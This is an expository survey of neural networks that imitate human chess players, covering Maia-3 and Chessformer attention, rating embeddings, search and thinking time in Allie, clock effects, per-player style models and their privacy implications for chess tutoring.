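A transformer works on a list of items called tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or parts of words. In Maia-2's attention step they are the feature maps, and in Chessformer they are the 64 squares of the board. For each square, 12 numbers show which piece stands there, if any. Maia-3 receives these for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 96 numbers per square, plus two rating embeddings of 128 numbers each, so each token starts as a list of 352 numbers.

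Attention on its own takes no account of where tokens are relative to one another, so designers have to supply this information. In text, the distance between two words is a good guide. Distance works badly in chess, because a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move, but only if there is a bishop on that diagonal and nothing in its way. Chessformer handles this with Geometric Attention Bias, which adds a second term to the attention score between squares i and j:

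s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij

B is a table with a number for every pair of squares. The network builds it as a weighted sum of learned templates, B = w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ, and calculates the weights w from a summary of the whole position. The two larger Maia-3 models have 128 templates each, and the smallest has 64. Each attention head has its own weights, so one head can follow rook moves while another follows knight moves.

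Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. The first term gives high scores to the important pieces, and the second to the squares a rook could reach from c1 on an otherwise empty board. Their sum directs the rook's attention to the knight. When the researchers replaced the geometric term with simpler position encodings in the 5-million-parameter model, accuracy fell from 55.4% to about 54.7%.

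Maia-3 chooses its move by a similar comparison. It computes a query for each square as a starting point and a key for each square as a destination, and multiplies them to get a 64 × 64 table of scores. The score for moving a knight from g1 to f3, for example, is in the row for g1 and the column for f3. Castling counts as a king move of two squares. Promotions need extra scores, since a pawn reaching the last rank can become any of four pieces.

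### A continuous scale of skill

Maia-3 also replaces Maia-2's categories with a continuous scale. It learns only two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for a rating of 5000, and mixes them to represent any rating k in between:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

In Maia-3, γ for a player rated 1500 is 3500/5000, or 0.7, so her embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1600 the mix is 68% and 32%. A small change in rating always makes a small change in the input. Maia-2 gives players rated 1500 and 1599 the same embedding, but a player rated 1600 gets a different one that the network learned separately.

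Monroe and colleagues took this method from Allie, whose search and timing are covered in the next section. They did not report the shares of monotonic and transitional positions for Maia-3, so nobody has shown that it is more coherent than Maia-2 by those measures. A continuous input rules out abrupt jumps in the probabilities, but the probability of the best move could still rise and fall as the rating increases.

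*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* offers some evidence of how the rating input affects Maia-3's internal computation. David Litman raised the input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and, at each rating, measured how much removing each attention head individually changed the score of a particular move. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes. For knight forks of king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network, increasing at every one of the 18 steps. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved about half a layer deeper, again without reversing.

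As the rating rose, moves that let the opponent capture a piece for free became less likely, but the computation behind their scores still moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. The shift therefore did not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. The rating input seems to change the computation gradually across the whole range, though this does not show whether the resulting predictions change with rating as human play does.

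Predictions at very low ratings need particular caution. Siu and Istead's UniMaia, which reads the players' ratings from a written prompt, also changes its predictions fairly smoothly with rating. But at ratings far below those in its training games, it drifts back towards stronger play. The researchers think this happens because they built it on a strong engine's network. Maia-3 isn't built on one, but its training games can't include players rated close to 0 either.

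The *Maia-3* software from CSSLab, the Toronto laboratory behind the models, lets users set each player's rating separately. It predicts likely moves and the chances of a win, draw and loss between players with those ratings. For a tutor, these chances usefully supplement the Lichess formula. The ratings are Blitz ratings because Maia-3 was trained on Blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025.

### How much more accurate Maia-3 is

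Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess Blitz games played in 2022. They left out openings, as well as positions after a player first dropped below 30 seconds on the clock.

| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
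| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia-1, network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |

Johnson reran Maia-2 and all three sizes of Maia-3 on a reconstructed test set containing 96% of the original positions, and every result was within 0.25 percentage points of the published one. The largest Maia-3 leads Maia-2 by 5.1 points, far more than Maia-2 gained over Maia-1.

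Part of this lead comes from giving Maia-3 the earlier positions in the game as well as the current one. Tang and colleagues had left earlier positions out of Maia-2 because they thought these had little effect on people's moves, and because puzzles and other isolated positions have no history. The smallest Maia-3 predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% with the seven previous positions. Extending the history to 31 positions made no difference. Even without history, this model beat Maia-2 by 2 percentage points with less than a quarter of the parameters. Monroe and colleagues occasionally hid some of the history during training so that Maia-3 could also handle isolated positions. The general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 also receives the earlier moves, which probably helps explain why it outperformed Maia-2.

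History helps most in modeling weaker players, and larger models help most with stronger ones. Johnson's second test, on 4.8 million Blitz positions from April 2026, shows the effect of size. The last column gives the results for his own system, ChessMimic.

| Rating of player to move | Maia-2 | Maia-3, smallest | Maia-3, largest | ChessMimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
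| 1200–1300 | 51.4% | 54.0% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% |
| 1800–1900 | 53.9% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 57.7% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 59.8% |

The largest Maia-3 has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its accuracy is 2.7 percentage points higher for players above 2200 but only 0.9 points higher for players below 1000. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to capture, so a larger model has more to learn. If so, a larger model would improve a tutor for beginners only slightly, and more information about the particular player might help more.

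ChessMimic goes back to separate networks for 14 rating bands, each with a move predictor of about 9 million parameters. It beats Maia-2 in every band and falls between the smallest and medium Maia-3 models. ChessMimic also receives recent moves and the player's remaining time, which Maia-2 does not, so the comparison shows that separate networks can still be accurate but doesn't isolate their effect. Johnson points out that a developer can retrain one band without making the others worse.

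Johnson did not measure how coherent the bands are, but his training method may make them more so. He trained only the network for 1800–1900 from scratch and made the other 13 by briefly training copies of it on games from their own bands. Maia-1's networks had no such common starting point. On the puzzles, ChessMimic's accuracy rises with every band, from 52.6% below 1000 to 76.5% above 2200. This average can rise even if predictions for individual positions are erratic, which would be a problem for a tutor because it works with individual positions.

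### The same design in a strong engine

Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to strengthen Leela. They trained a version with 191 million parameters and no rating inputs on Leela's games against itself. They then played Leela with this network against Leela with an older convolutional network of about the same size, in 2,000-game matches at three time limits.

The new network gained between 105 and 112 Elo points. At the shortest time limit, it won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish between versions 16 and 17 gained about 46 points in similar tests. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later finished ahead of Stockfish in several online engine tournaments, including a knockout event in which Leela beat Stockfish in the final.

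One architecture can therefore now provide both the domain model and the student model of a chess tutor. The two models are still separate networks, and one is an expert while the other imitates a club player mainly because they learned from different games.

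## Playing at the right strength and speed

The accuracy figures for Maia-3 and its rivals measure only how well they predict single moves. A tutor may also need a model that plays, either as a sparring partner for the student or as a stand-in for her. With a stand-in, the tutor could play out a position many times to see how often someone at the student's level would win it. A model that predicts moves well can still be bad in both roles, because its playing strength depends on how it chooses moves from the probabilities it predicts.

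Suppose that in some position 55% of players rated 1400 find the right move, and the other 45% are split evenly among nine blunders. A model that has learned these percentages exactly will never err here if it always plays the most likely move. If it instead samples, choosing each move with its predicted probability, it will err 45% of the time, as the players do.

The top choice still predicts the player's move better, matching it 55% of the time. A sampled move matches only 32.5% of the time, because the model and the player must happen to pick the same move. But over ten such positions, players rated 1400 make four or five blunders on average, while a model that always plays its top choice makes none.

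Always playing the top choice has the opposite effect in positions where most people make the same mistake. The Maia networks for 1100 to 1400 predict the tempting pawn push to b6, so a bot that always played their top choice would push every time, although some players at that level would see the problem. A learner practising against it would meet common mistakes too often and unusual ones hardly at all. She might get good at setting a few well-known traps but get little practice at punishing the less common blunders that real opponents make.

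A setting called temperature, or T, allows a compromise between plain sampling and always playing the top choice. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A T of 1 gives plain sampling, and values close to 0 give the top choice almost every time. At T = 0.5, the probability of the right move in the example rises from 55% to 93%, so the model errs 7% of the time.

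### Why Maia bots outplay the players they imitate

Maia 1100 was trained on games by players rated 1100–1199, but the bot that uses it on Lichess is much stronger than they are. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the bot's Blitz rating as 1487. Lichess has listed it at 1510 in Rapid and 1582 in Classical, the slowest format, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600. Even the Blitz rating is nearly 340 points above the middle of the training range, which by the Elo formula gives the bot an expected score of 0.87 against the players it imitates.

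*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Each member makes mistakes that the others would not, and these tend to average out. This happens in the example above, where no single blunder gets enough votes to beat the right move.

Jacob and colleagues give the same explanation, but noticed that the advantage disappears at higher ratings. From one Maia bot to the next, strength increases much less than it does among the players they learned from. Maia 1900 appears to be clearly weaker than a typical player rated 1950 in everything except Bullet, where games are so fast that people have little time to calculate. Averaging removes stray errors, but it can't make up for a network's lack of search when strong players have time to calculate.

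A beginner who assumed the Maia 1100 bot was her equal would lose most of her games and might conclude that she is worse than she is. Mistaking the bot's strength for hers matters more if a tutor uses the model to decide what she can handle. Suppose a win requires 20 accurate moves in a row and she has a 90% chance of finding each one. She will succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), but a model that always plays the most likely move will succeed every time. A tutor relying on that model would be as likely as Stockfish to recommend the bishop-and-knight ending to her.

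Sampling avoids this problem only if the model's small probabilities are accurate. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, imagines a model that always assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to weird blunders. It would blunder about twice in a 40-move game, which is hopeless against a good player. Its accuracy at predicting a strong player's moves would barely drop, because its top choice would always be the right move.

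### Search that stays close to human play

Search can supply the missing calculation, but Maia's developers had found that it made their predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues addressed this with KL-regularised search, which rewards good moves and charges a penalty for departing from human play. For a single decision, its objective is to maximise

U(π) = Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

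Here τ is the human policy, Q(a) is the value that search finds for move a, and π is the policy the program will use. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and becomes large when π gives substantial probability to moves that people almost never play. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. If the values are fixed, the best policy is

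π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

so the program starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the value of the move. An invented position with three moves shows the effect:

| Move | Value | Human policy | Policy at λ = 1 | Policy at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting push | +0.1 | 60% | 50.1% | 16.8% |
| Sound capture | +0.5 | 39.9% | 49.7% | 82.6% |
| Obscure engine move | +0.7 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

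With the smaller penalty, the program usually avoids the trap, as a stronger player would. It still almost never plays the obscure move, even though that move has the highest value and an ordinary engine would always play it.

Jacob and colleagues used this exact objective for the board game Diplomacy, in which players move simultaneously. In chess they could use ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, because it approximately maximises a close variant with π and τ exchanged in the penalty. Working backwards from its rule for choosing moves gives a λ of about c/√N, where c is the search constant and N the number of simulations. Running more simulations therefore lets the search stray further from human play, just as lowering c does. (The paper prints this variant with a plus sign before the penalty and makes λ grow with √N, but neither fits the rule.)

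The researchers then had Maia 1900 with search play against the same network without search, in 1,000 games for each value of c, with both sides sampling their moves. Most values made the program stronger and better at predicting human moves. With some, it won more than 90% of the games while predicting better than the plain network. A 90% score corresponds to a difference of about 380 Elo points, and the researchers estimate that Maia 1900 is hundreds of points below its target. They did not test the combination against people, so they did not show that it would close that gap.

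Search helped even more when a network predicted the moves of players rated above its training range. This suggests that improving players come to play a little more like their former selves with some search added. For the strongest players, the benefit is clear even in fast games. Carlson reduced the prediction loss for Blitz players rated above 3000 by 18.5% by adding Stockfish's scores to Maia-3's candidate moves.

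### Allie and thinking time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, tested the idea against people. Their model, Allie, treats a chess game as a text in which the words are moves. It began as GPT-2, a language model, and the researchers retrained it on 91 million Blitz games. Each game starts with the players' ratings and the time control, followed by every move in order. At each point, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would think about it and the result of the game. Its loss for one move is

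l = −log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and v the predicted and actual results. Resigning counts as one more possible move.

Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the human players' actual times at 0.70, although they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did and in only 0.1% of the others. To resign, it had to rate resignation as more likely than any legal move and predict a near-certain loss.

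Zhang and colleagues used the predicted thinking time, t̂, to decide how much Allie should search. The number of simulations is k · t̂, rounded down, with the constant k set so that the average is 50. If the average prediction were 5 seconds, k would be 10. Allie would then run 10 simulations for an obvious recapture predicted to take a person one second, and 200 for a critical position predicted to take 20 seconds.

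Over several weeks, four versions of Allie and a set of Maia-1 networks played 7,483 Blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. The researchers sorted opponents into groups spanning 200 rating points each and calculated each program's performance rating, the rating implied by its results, against each group. The error is the difference between this rating and the opponents' average rating, so a program that exactly matched its opponents' strength would have an error of zero.

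| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100 | Performance against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1, network nearest the rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top choice with rating set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

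Adaptive search raised Allie's performance against players rated 2500 by 392 points over plain sampling but hardly changed its move-matching accuracy. Two models can therefore predict human moves almost equally well but differ greatly in strength. Accuracy counts every move equally, whereas a single blunder can lose a game between strong players.

The version with a fixed 50 simulations searched just as much on average, yet performed 210 points worse against the strongest group, so it mattered that Allie searched most where people would think longest. Allie also fell 240 points short when it played its top choice with the rating set to 2500, which supports the view that removing stray errors cannot replace calculation.

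Against players rated 1100, plain sampling came closest to matching their strength, with an error of 34 points, while adaptive search was 96 points too strong. If the games were evenly divided, each figure would be based on fewer than 200 games, and chance alone could easily move it by 25 points. Still, the results give no sign that a beginner's sparring partner needs search. Search is necessary in a sparring partner for an expert, who would otherwise get used to opponents who blunder away their advantage.

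In a survey after the games, many players were positive about Allie, but some complained of blunders late in the game and of long pauses when only one move was reasonable. They all knew they were playing a bot, which may have influenced their answers. The complaint about pauses is more convincing than the one about blunders, because Allie's accuracy improves towards the end of a game, while it predicts one thinking time for each position, whichever move it then plays.

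### Running out of time

People play worse when they are short of time, and most human-play models cannot reproduce this. Maia-3's training data leave out all positions after a player first drops below 30 seconds. Allie learned from such positions, but its inputs include the time control and not the time remaining, so it cannot distinguish a player with four minutes left from one with four seconds.

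In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) measured how much timing information matters by training two 23-million-parameter models based on Maia-3's design. One received both players' remaining time, the time control and the time spent on each of the last eight ply, while the other received none of this. They tested both on about 1.5 million moves from May 2026.

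The clock added only 0.7 percentage points to accuracy overall, but 2.5 points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. (The clock helped Kumar S's Otter more, and at every rating level, but Otter learned only from Rapid games and has a different design, so the two overall gains are hard to compare.)

The effect on the quality of play was clearer. People's average loss per move rose from 60 centipawns with plenty of time to 136 in severe time trouble. Moves sampled from the clock-aware model lost almost the same amount as the human moves at every stage. The model without the clock had learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it played slightly worse than people when there was plenty of time and better than them, by 15 centipawns a move, in severe time trouble.

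Positions in time trouble might also be harder in themselves, so Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock while keeping the positions the same. In actual time-trouble positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the clock-aware model on 11.4% and the other model on 9.5%. When they gave the clock-aware model the same positions with a comfortable clock and unhurried recent moves, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

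By that estimate, time pressure causes roughly a fifth of the blunders in these positions. A tutor could run the same test on a student's own blunder. If the model is much less likely to make the mistake when given more time, the student may need to manage her clock better, and a lesson on the position may not help. A tutor whose model ignores the clock cannot make this distinction and might treat every hurried mistake as a gap in the student's knowledge.

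Including the clock as an input also improves a model's predictions of thinking time. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds a move on average. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the model without it predicted 3.1. A sparring partner that took 3.1 seconds a move in time trouble would often lose on time, so the student would win games without outplaying it.

Dziwniel and Lu also predict a separate time for each possible move, which could fix the pauses that Allie's opponents disliked. The average error was 2.33 seconds when they used the time predicted for the move the person played, and 2.43 when they averaged over the moves the model rated likely. It rose to 3.75 when they removed the part of the prediction that depends on the move. This increase probably exaggerates the benefit of predicting a time for each move, because they removed that part from a finished model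 instead of training one without it. They have not yet tested whether people find the resulting bot more convincing.

### Chessbook-1, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0

In October 2026, Marcus compared Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie, with his own model, Chessbook-1, which he had built over ten months as the opponent for training games on the site Chessbook. He tested all three on games from September 2026, which were played after their training data ended.

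Allie 2.0, Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 were practically tied on 28,000 Blitz positions without time scrambles, predicting 57.5%, 57.3% and 57.3% of the players' moves. A version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40%. On another 30,000 positions from games at every speed, Allie 2.0 was about a percentage point ahead at most ratings. Chessbook-1 had a small lead over Maia-3, mostly from Bullet games and moves made in the last seconds on the clock.

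Marcus also graded the models out of 100 on several abilities, and here they differ much more:

| Ability | Chessbook-1 (199 million parameters) | Maia-3 (79 million) | Allie 2.0 (5.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Matching strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | Not available | 73 |
| Predicting who wins | 97 | 80 | 99 |

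The grades depend on Marcus's choice of scale, so the order of the models is more informative than the size of the gaps. He ranks Allie 2.0 first, ahead of his own model, in three of the five rows, including time scrambles. His claim that only Chessbook-1 plays at the right strength at every rating most needs an independent check, preferably in games against people, as in the original Allie study.

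Marcus found that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings. If so, a beginner practicing against it would face opponents above her level, and a tutor using it to stand in for her would expect her to win positions that she couldn't. Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the rating scale, so its ratings would be least reliable for beginners and experts. Like the first Allie, it also predicts thinking time without considering the move, so a student could again see it pause before a forced recapture and wrongly suspect she had missed something.

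## Describing a player by more than a rating

Two players rated 1400 can lose for different reasons. One reaches good positions and then mishandles the endings, while the other plays endings well but often enters them a piece down. In any position, a model given only their ratings and clocks makes the same predictions for both, so a tutor built on it would give them the same lessons. To do better, the tutor would have to learn how each player differs from others rated 1400, using however many games that player has played.

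### Recognising players from their moves

Players of similar strength differ enough for a program to tell them apart. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted a method for recognising speakers by their voices. Their network converts the board positions before and after each move into 320 numbers. A transformer combines these numbers for one player's moves in a game into a game vector of 512 numbers, and the average of her game vectors is her player vector.

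During training, the network compares each game with the average vectors of 40 players. The loss for a game by player j is

L = −S_j + log Σ exp(S_k)

where S_k measures how similar the game's vector is to player k's average, and the sum runs over all 40 players. The loss is low only when the game is much closer to its own player's average than to anyone else's. After training on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players, the network can compute a vector for someone new from 100 games and look for the closest match among known players.

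The researchers tested the network on 578 new players, with 2,844 candidates to choose from. Given whole games, the network identified 98% of them, but a simple baseline that looked only at opening moves identified 93%. Many people repeat a few openings from memory, so this result is weak evidence of how they make decisions. When the researchers removed the opening by starting each game at move 15, the network still identified 86%, while the baseline, now using the first few moves after the cut, identified only 24%.

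The opening still influenced these later moves. Strong players' vectors clustered by their favourite first move, even though the network had not seen it. When the researchers split each player's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn, the average vectors of the two groups were typically as far apart as those of two different people. The network may recognise players partly by the kinds of position they reach, as well as by what they do in them.

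### Fine-tuning Maia on one person's games

A tutor needs to predict a student's moves, which is harder than recognising her. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the Maia 1900 network on the games of each of 400 Lichess players, all of whom had played at least 20,000 Blitz games. On average, the personal networks predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the Maia network closest to the player's rating.

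They also tried players with fewer games:

| Games played | Nearest Maia | Fine-tuned Maia |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorised details that did not recur. The first column overstates how much data the method needs, since the researchers used only some of each player's games. The median player in the 5,000-game group supplied about 2,400 games for training, which is still far more than most people have played.

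The personal networks can also identify players. The researchers ran all 400 on 100 games by an unknown player and chose the network that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98% of the time. A personal network may predict its player's moves only slightly better than a general model does, but over many moves that is enough to identify her. If the games contain 3,000 moves, a network that is right 55% of the time will predict about 1,650 of them, and one that is right 50% of the time about 1,500. Chance would typically shift either total by only about 27, much less than the difference of 150.

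### Learning a new player from 20 games

Later methods need fewer games from each player because players share most of the network. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) trained one model for 47,864 players. The model contains a set of small adjustments to a Maia-like network, and each player's style vector of 256 numbers sets how they are mixed. Style vectors raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. The underlying network receives no ratings, so the vectors also have to represent each player's strength, and the gain over a model given ratings would be smaller.

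*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Maia4All, which starts from Maia-2 and its rating embeddings. The researchers first chose very active players at every level as prototypes, gave each one her own embedding, and trained the whole network on up to about 2,500 games per prototype. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose play most resembles hers. Maia4All averages their embeddings, giving the closest matches more weight, and then adjusts the result using the new player's games. The rest of the network stays fixed, which helps prevent overfitting.

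The researchers tested this on 110 new players, ten from each of Maia-2's rating categories:

| Model | With 20 games | With 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, embedding adjusted to the player | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Twenty games therefore bring a gain of 1.8 points, the same as fine-tuning brought to players with 5,000 games. Finding similar prototypes accounts for 0.7 points. Some of the rest may come from the extra training on the prototypes' games, which could improve predictions for everyone. The researchers did not test a network with the same extra training but one embedding per rating category, which would have shown how much the extra training contributes.

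### How much identity adds to a rating

Maia-3 already predicts moves much better than the models these methods started from, so knowing who the player is may improve its predictions less. Carlson tested this by adding a vector of 32 numbers for each player to Matilda, his system for adjusting Maia-3's predictions. This lowered the average prediction loss by 1.1% for 3,922 club players. The reduction was largest for the weakest players, at 1.4% for ratings of 1000–1250, and fell to 0.3% for ratings of 2250–2500.

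For players above 2500, the loss fell by 0.4%, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the move played from 34.3% to 34.4%. Accuracy stayed at 62.8%.

Carlson also measured how quickly the vector becomes useful for a new club player. After ten of her moves it made predictions worse, after about 60 (roughly two games) it made no difference, and after 500 it lowered the loss by 0.9%. But starting with the average vector of other players in her 250-point rating band lowered the loss by 0.8% without using any of her moves. Much of the apparent benefit of a new player's vector may therefore come from correcting the predictions for everyone at her level.

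These gains are much smaller than the 4 to 5 points from fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could change the whole network, used thousands of games per player and started from a weaker model. None of these studies fine-tuned all of Maia-3 on one club player's games, so a long-standing student might benefit more than Carlson's results suggest.

### Opening habits and lasting weaknesses

Knowing a student's recurring mistakes is more useful to a tutor than knowing her favourite opening. Among players above 2500, Carlson found that knowing a player's identity helped predict moves most in the opening, where it lowered the loss by 1.35% over the first ten ply. It also helped more with castling and quiet pawn moves than with checks, and made no clear difference for knight forks. When players had under ten seconds left, their personal vectors made the predictions slightly worse.

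Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, found a similar pattern among eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. He trained a model of each player without using any of their games against one another, then had the models play each other and compared those games with 1,609 real ones. He scored the difference between the two sets from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). One method, re-ranking the five most likely moves with a style vector, reduced the difference in openings from 0.55 to 0.44, although some of this drop may reflect the small number of real games. The difference in wins, draws and losses stayed at 0.16.

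Hanna then tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight style vectors to the eight players. The correct assignment matched the players' real openings best, but ranked only 8,096th at matching their results. A second method, which replaces the player's rating embedding with a personal one, improved the match to results slightly and the match to openings very little. A model can therefore learn a player's opening preferences without learning how well she plays those openings.

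The evidence for club players is more encouraging. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that their fine-tuned networks predicted moves more accurately than Maia throughout the game, although by ply 30 almost none of the positions had occurred in training. The networks were also more accurate on moves of every quality, including serious blunders. When the researchers used only blunders to identify players, accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. But those blunders included opening mistakes and made up about 35% of all moves, so many were probably ordinary errors.

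These individual patterns also seem to last. The fine-tuned networks were slightly more accurate on games from December 2020 than on the earlier test games, even though about half of their training games dated from the start of that year or earlier. Omi and colleagues split the games of each of 50 players into 50 separate sets and learned a style vector from each set. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players. Repeated openings could explain part of this consistency.

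Individual models of club players capture more than openings, but the studies do not sort mistakes by type. A tutor therefore cannot learn from the studies whether a student keeps overlooking knight forks, for example, or repeats one bad move in a familiar opening, two problems that need different lessons.

### Measuring style without matching moves

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argue that accuracy is the wrong test of whether a model imitates a player. People vary their moves, so a model can behave like a player without choosing the same move. The researchers added an embedding for each of 16 leading 20th-century players to Maia-2, which raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

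They proposed comparing the overall distribution of moves instead. Their method compresses the board before and after each move into a point on a two-dimensional map, divides the map into 225 cells and counts how many moves fall in each. It then compares the player's distribution P with the model's distribution Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here D is the KL divergence, which also appears in the penalty for departing from human play. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and games by different players differed by at least 0.101, so the measure distinguishes between people.

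Personal embeddings reduced the average divergence between model and player from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding search reduced it further, to 0.101, but accuracy fell sharply to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the map. In their comparison, Maia-2 also always played its top choice, which makes its moves less varied than a person's. Sampling from its policy might have given some of the same improvement without search.

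A model that gets the overall distribution right but mispredicts three moves in four would be little help to a tutor trying to predict a student's next move. Prediction loss addresses the objection to accuracy more directly, since it already accounts for people varying their moves.

### Describing players in words

A written description can also give a model more information than a rating does. Siu and Istead built UniMaia by connecting a language model to a frozen Leela network. A second set of layers combines the prompt with the board information and adds a correction at each layer of the Leela network. The corrections start at zero, so before training, UniMaia chooses the same moves as the Leela network.

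To train UniMaia, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write prompt templates, which a program filled in with details of real games, such as ratings, titles, time controls and openings. A user can therefore ask for a 1400 player who likes the Sicilian Defence. Such a request may supply some of the information that a style vector would otherwise have to learn from the player's games. But the templates describe only what Lichess records about a game. UniMaia was not trained on descriptions such as "neglects her king's safety", so a coach could not rely on it to imitate that weakness.

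Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) instead described moves using principles from chess textbooks. Their program tracks 16 features of the opening, including control of the centre, castling and early queen moves, and simple classifiers use these features to predict whether a player would choose a given move. The improvement in their paper's title, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess by 25%*, is relative to Maia. Their classifiers scored 80% to 84% for players rated 1200–1600, while Maia scored 47% to 53%.

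The two sets of scores appear to measure performance on different tasks. The classifiers judged one move at a time, on data split evenly between played and unplayed moves, so guessing would score 50%. Maia's scores seem to be its usual accuracy at picking the played move from all the legal ones. In a position with 30 legal moves, a classifier that was right 82% of the time would wrongly mark about five unplayed moves as played. When the researchers tried to predict how often players choose each move, they could not match Maia.

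The claimed improvement is therefore not evidence of better move prediction. The features could still help a coach, who can explain "you bring your queen out too early" more easily than a vector of 256 numbers. The study grouped players by rating, so it did not test whether the features can describe an individual student.

### The privacy cost

Any tutor that models individual players can also recognise them. Omi and colleagues identified players from 100 games with 94% accuracy among 47,864 candidates, and Tang and colleagues needed only about 20 games to reach 89% among 1,100. Lichess games are public, so a company that stored a student's style vector could use it to look for her anonymous accounts, which she might keep to try out new openings or to hide when she is online.

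A larger crowd offers only limited protection. McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed that the correct personal network will come out ahead of n − 1 others with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of moves exceeds

(24/ε²)(ln n + ln(1/δ))

where ε is its relative advantage in accuracy. With an advantage of 10%, about 20,000 moves are enough to pick the right player from 400 with 90% probability. For 40,000 players, the figure rises only to about 31,000. The formula assumes the same advantage over every rival, which is optimistic in a large group, but it is also cautious, since 100 games were enough in practice.

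Players can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their openings, though this means giving up lines they know well. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also warn that someone could prepare for a particular opponent by practising against a model of her. A model built to find a student's weaknesses could help her rivals exploit them.

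## Whether an imitation beginner knows what a beginner knows

A player rated 1100 leaves her knight where her opponent can take it for nothing. She may have missed the attack, or noticed it and then forgotten it while planning her own. A coach would want to know which, because a player who can't see threats needs different practice from one who sees them but doesn't act. Maia-2 could predict the blunder either way, since its training rewards it for matching her move, whatever her reason.

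Jiao and colleagues investigated two hypotheses about where Maia-2's own mistakes come from. Under H1, the network holds less knowledge about the position when the rating input is low, so its internal state barely represents the attack on the knight. Under H2, it holds the same knowledge at every rating but uses it differently when choosing a move.

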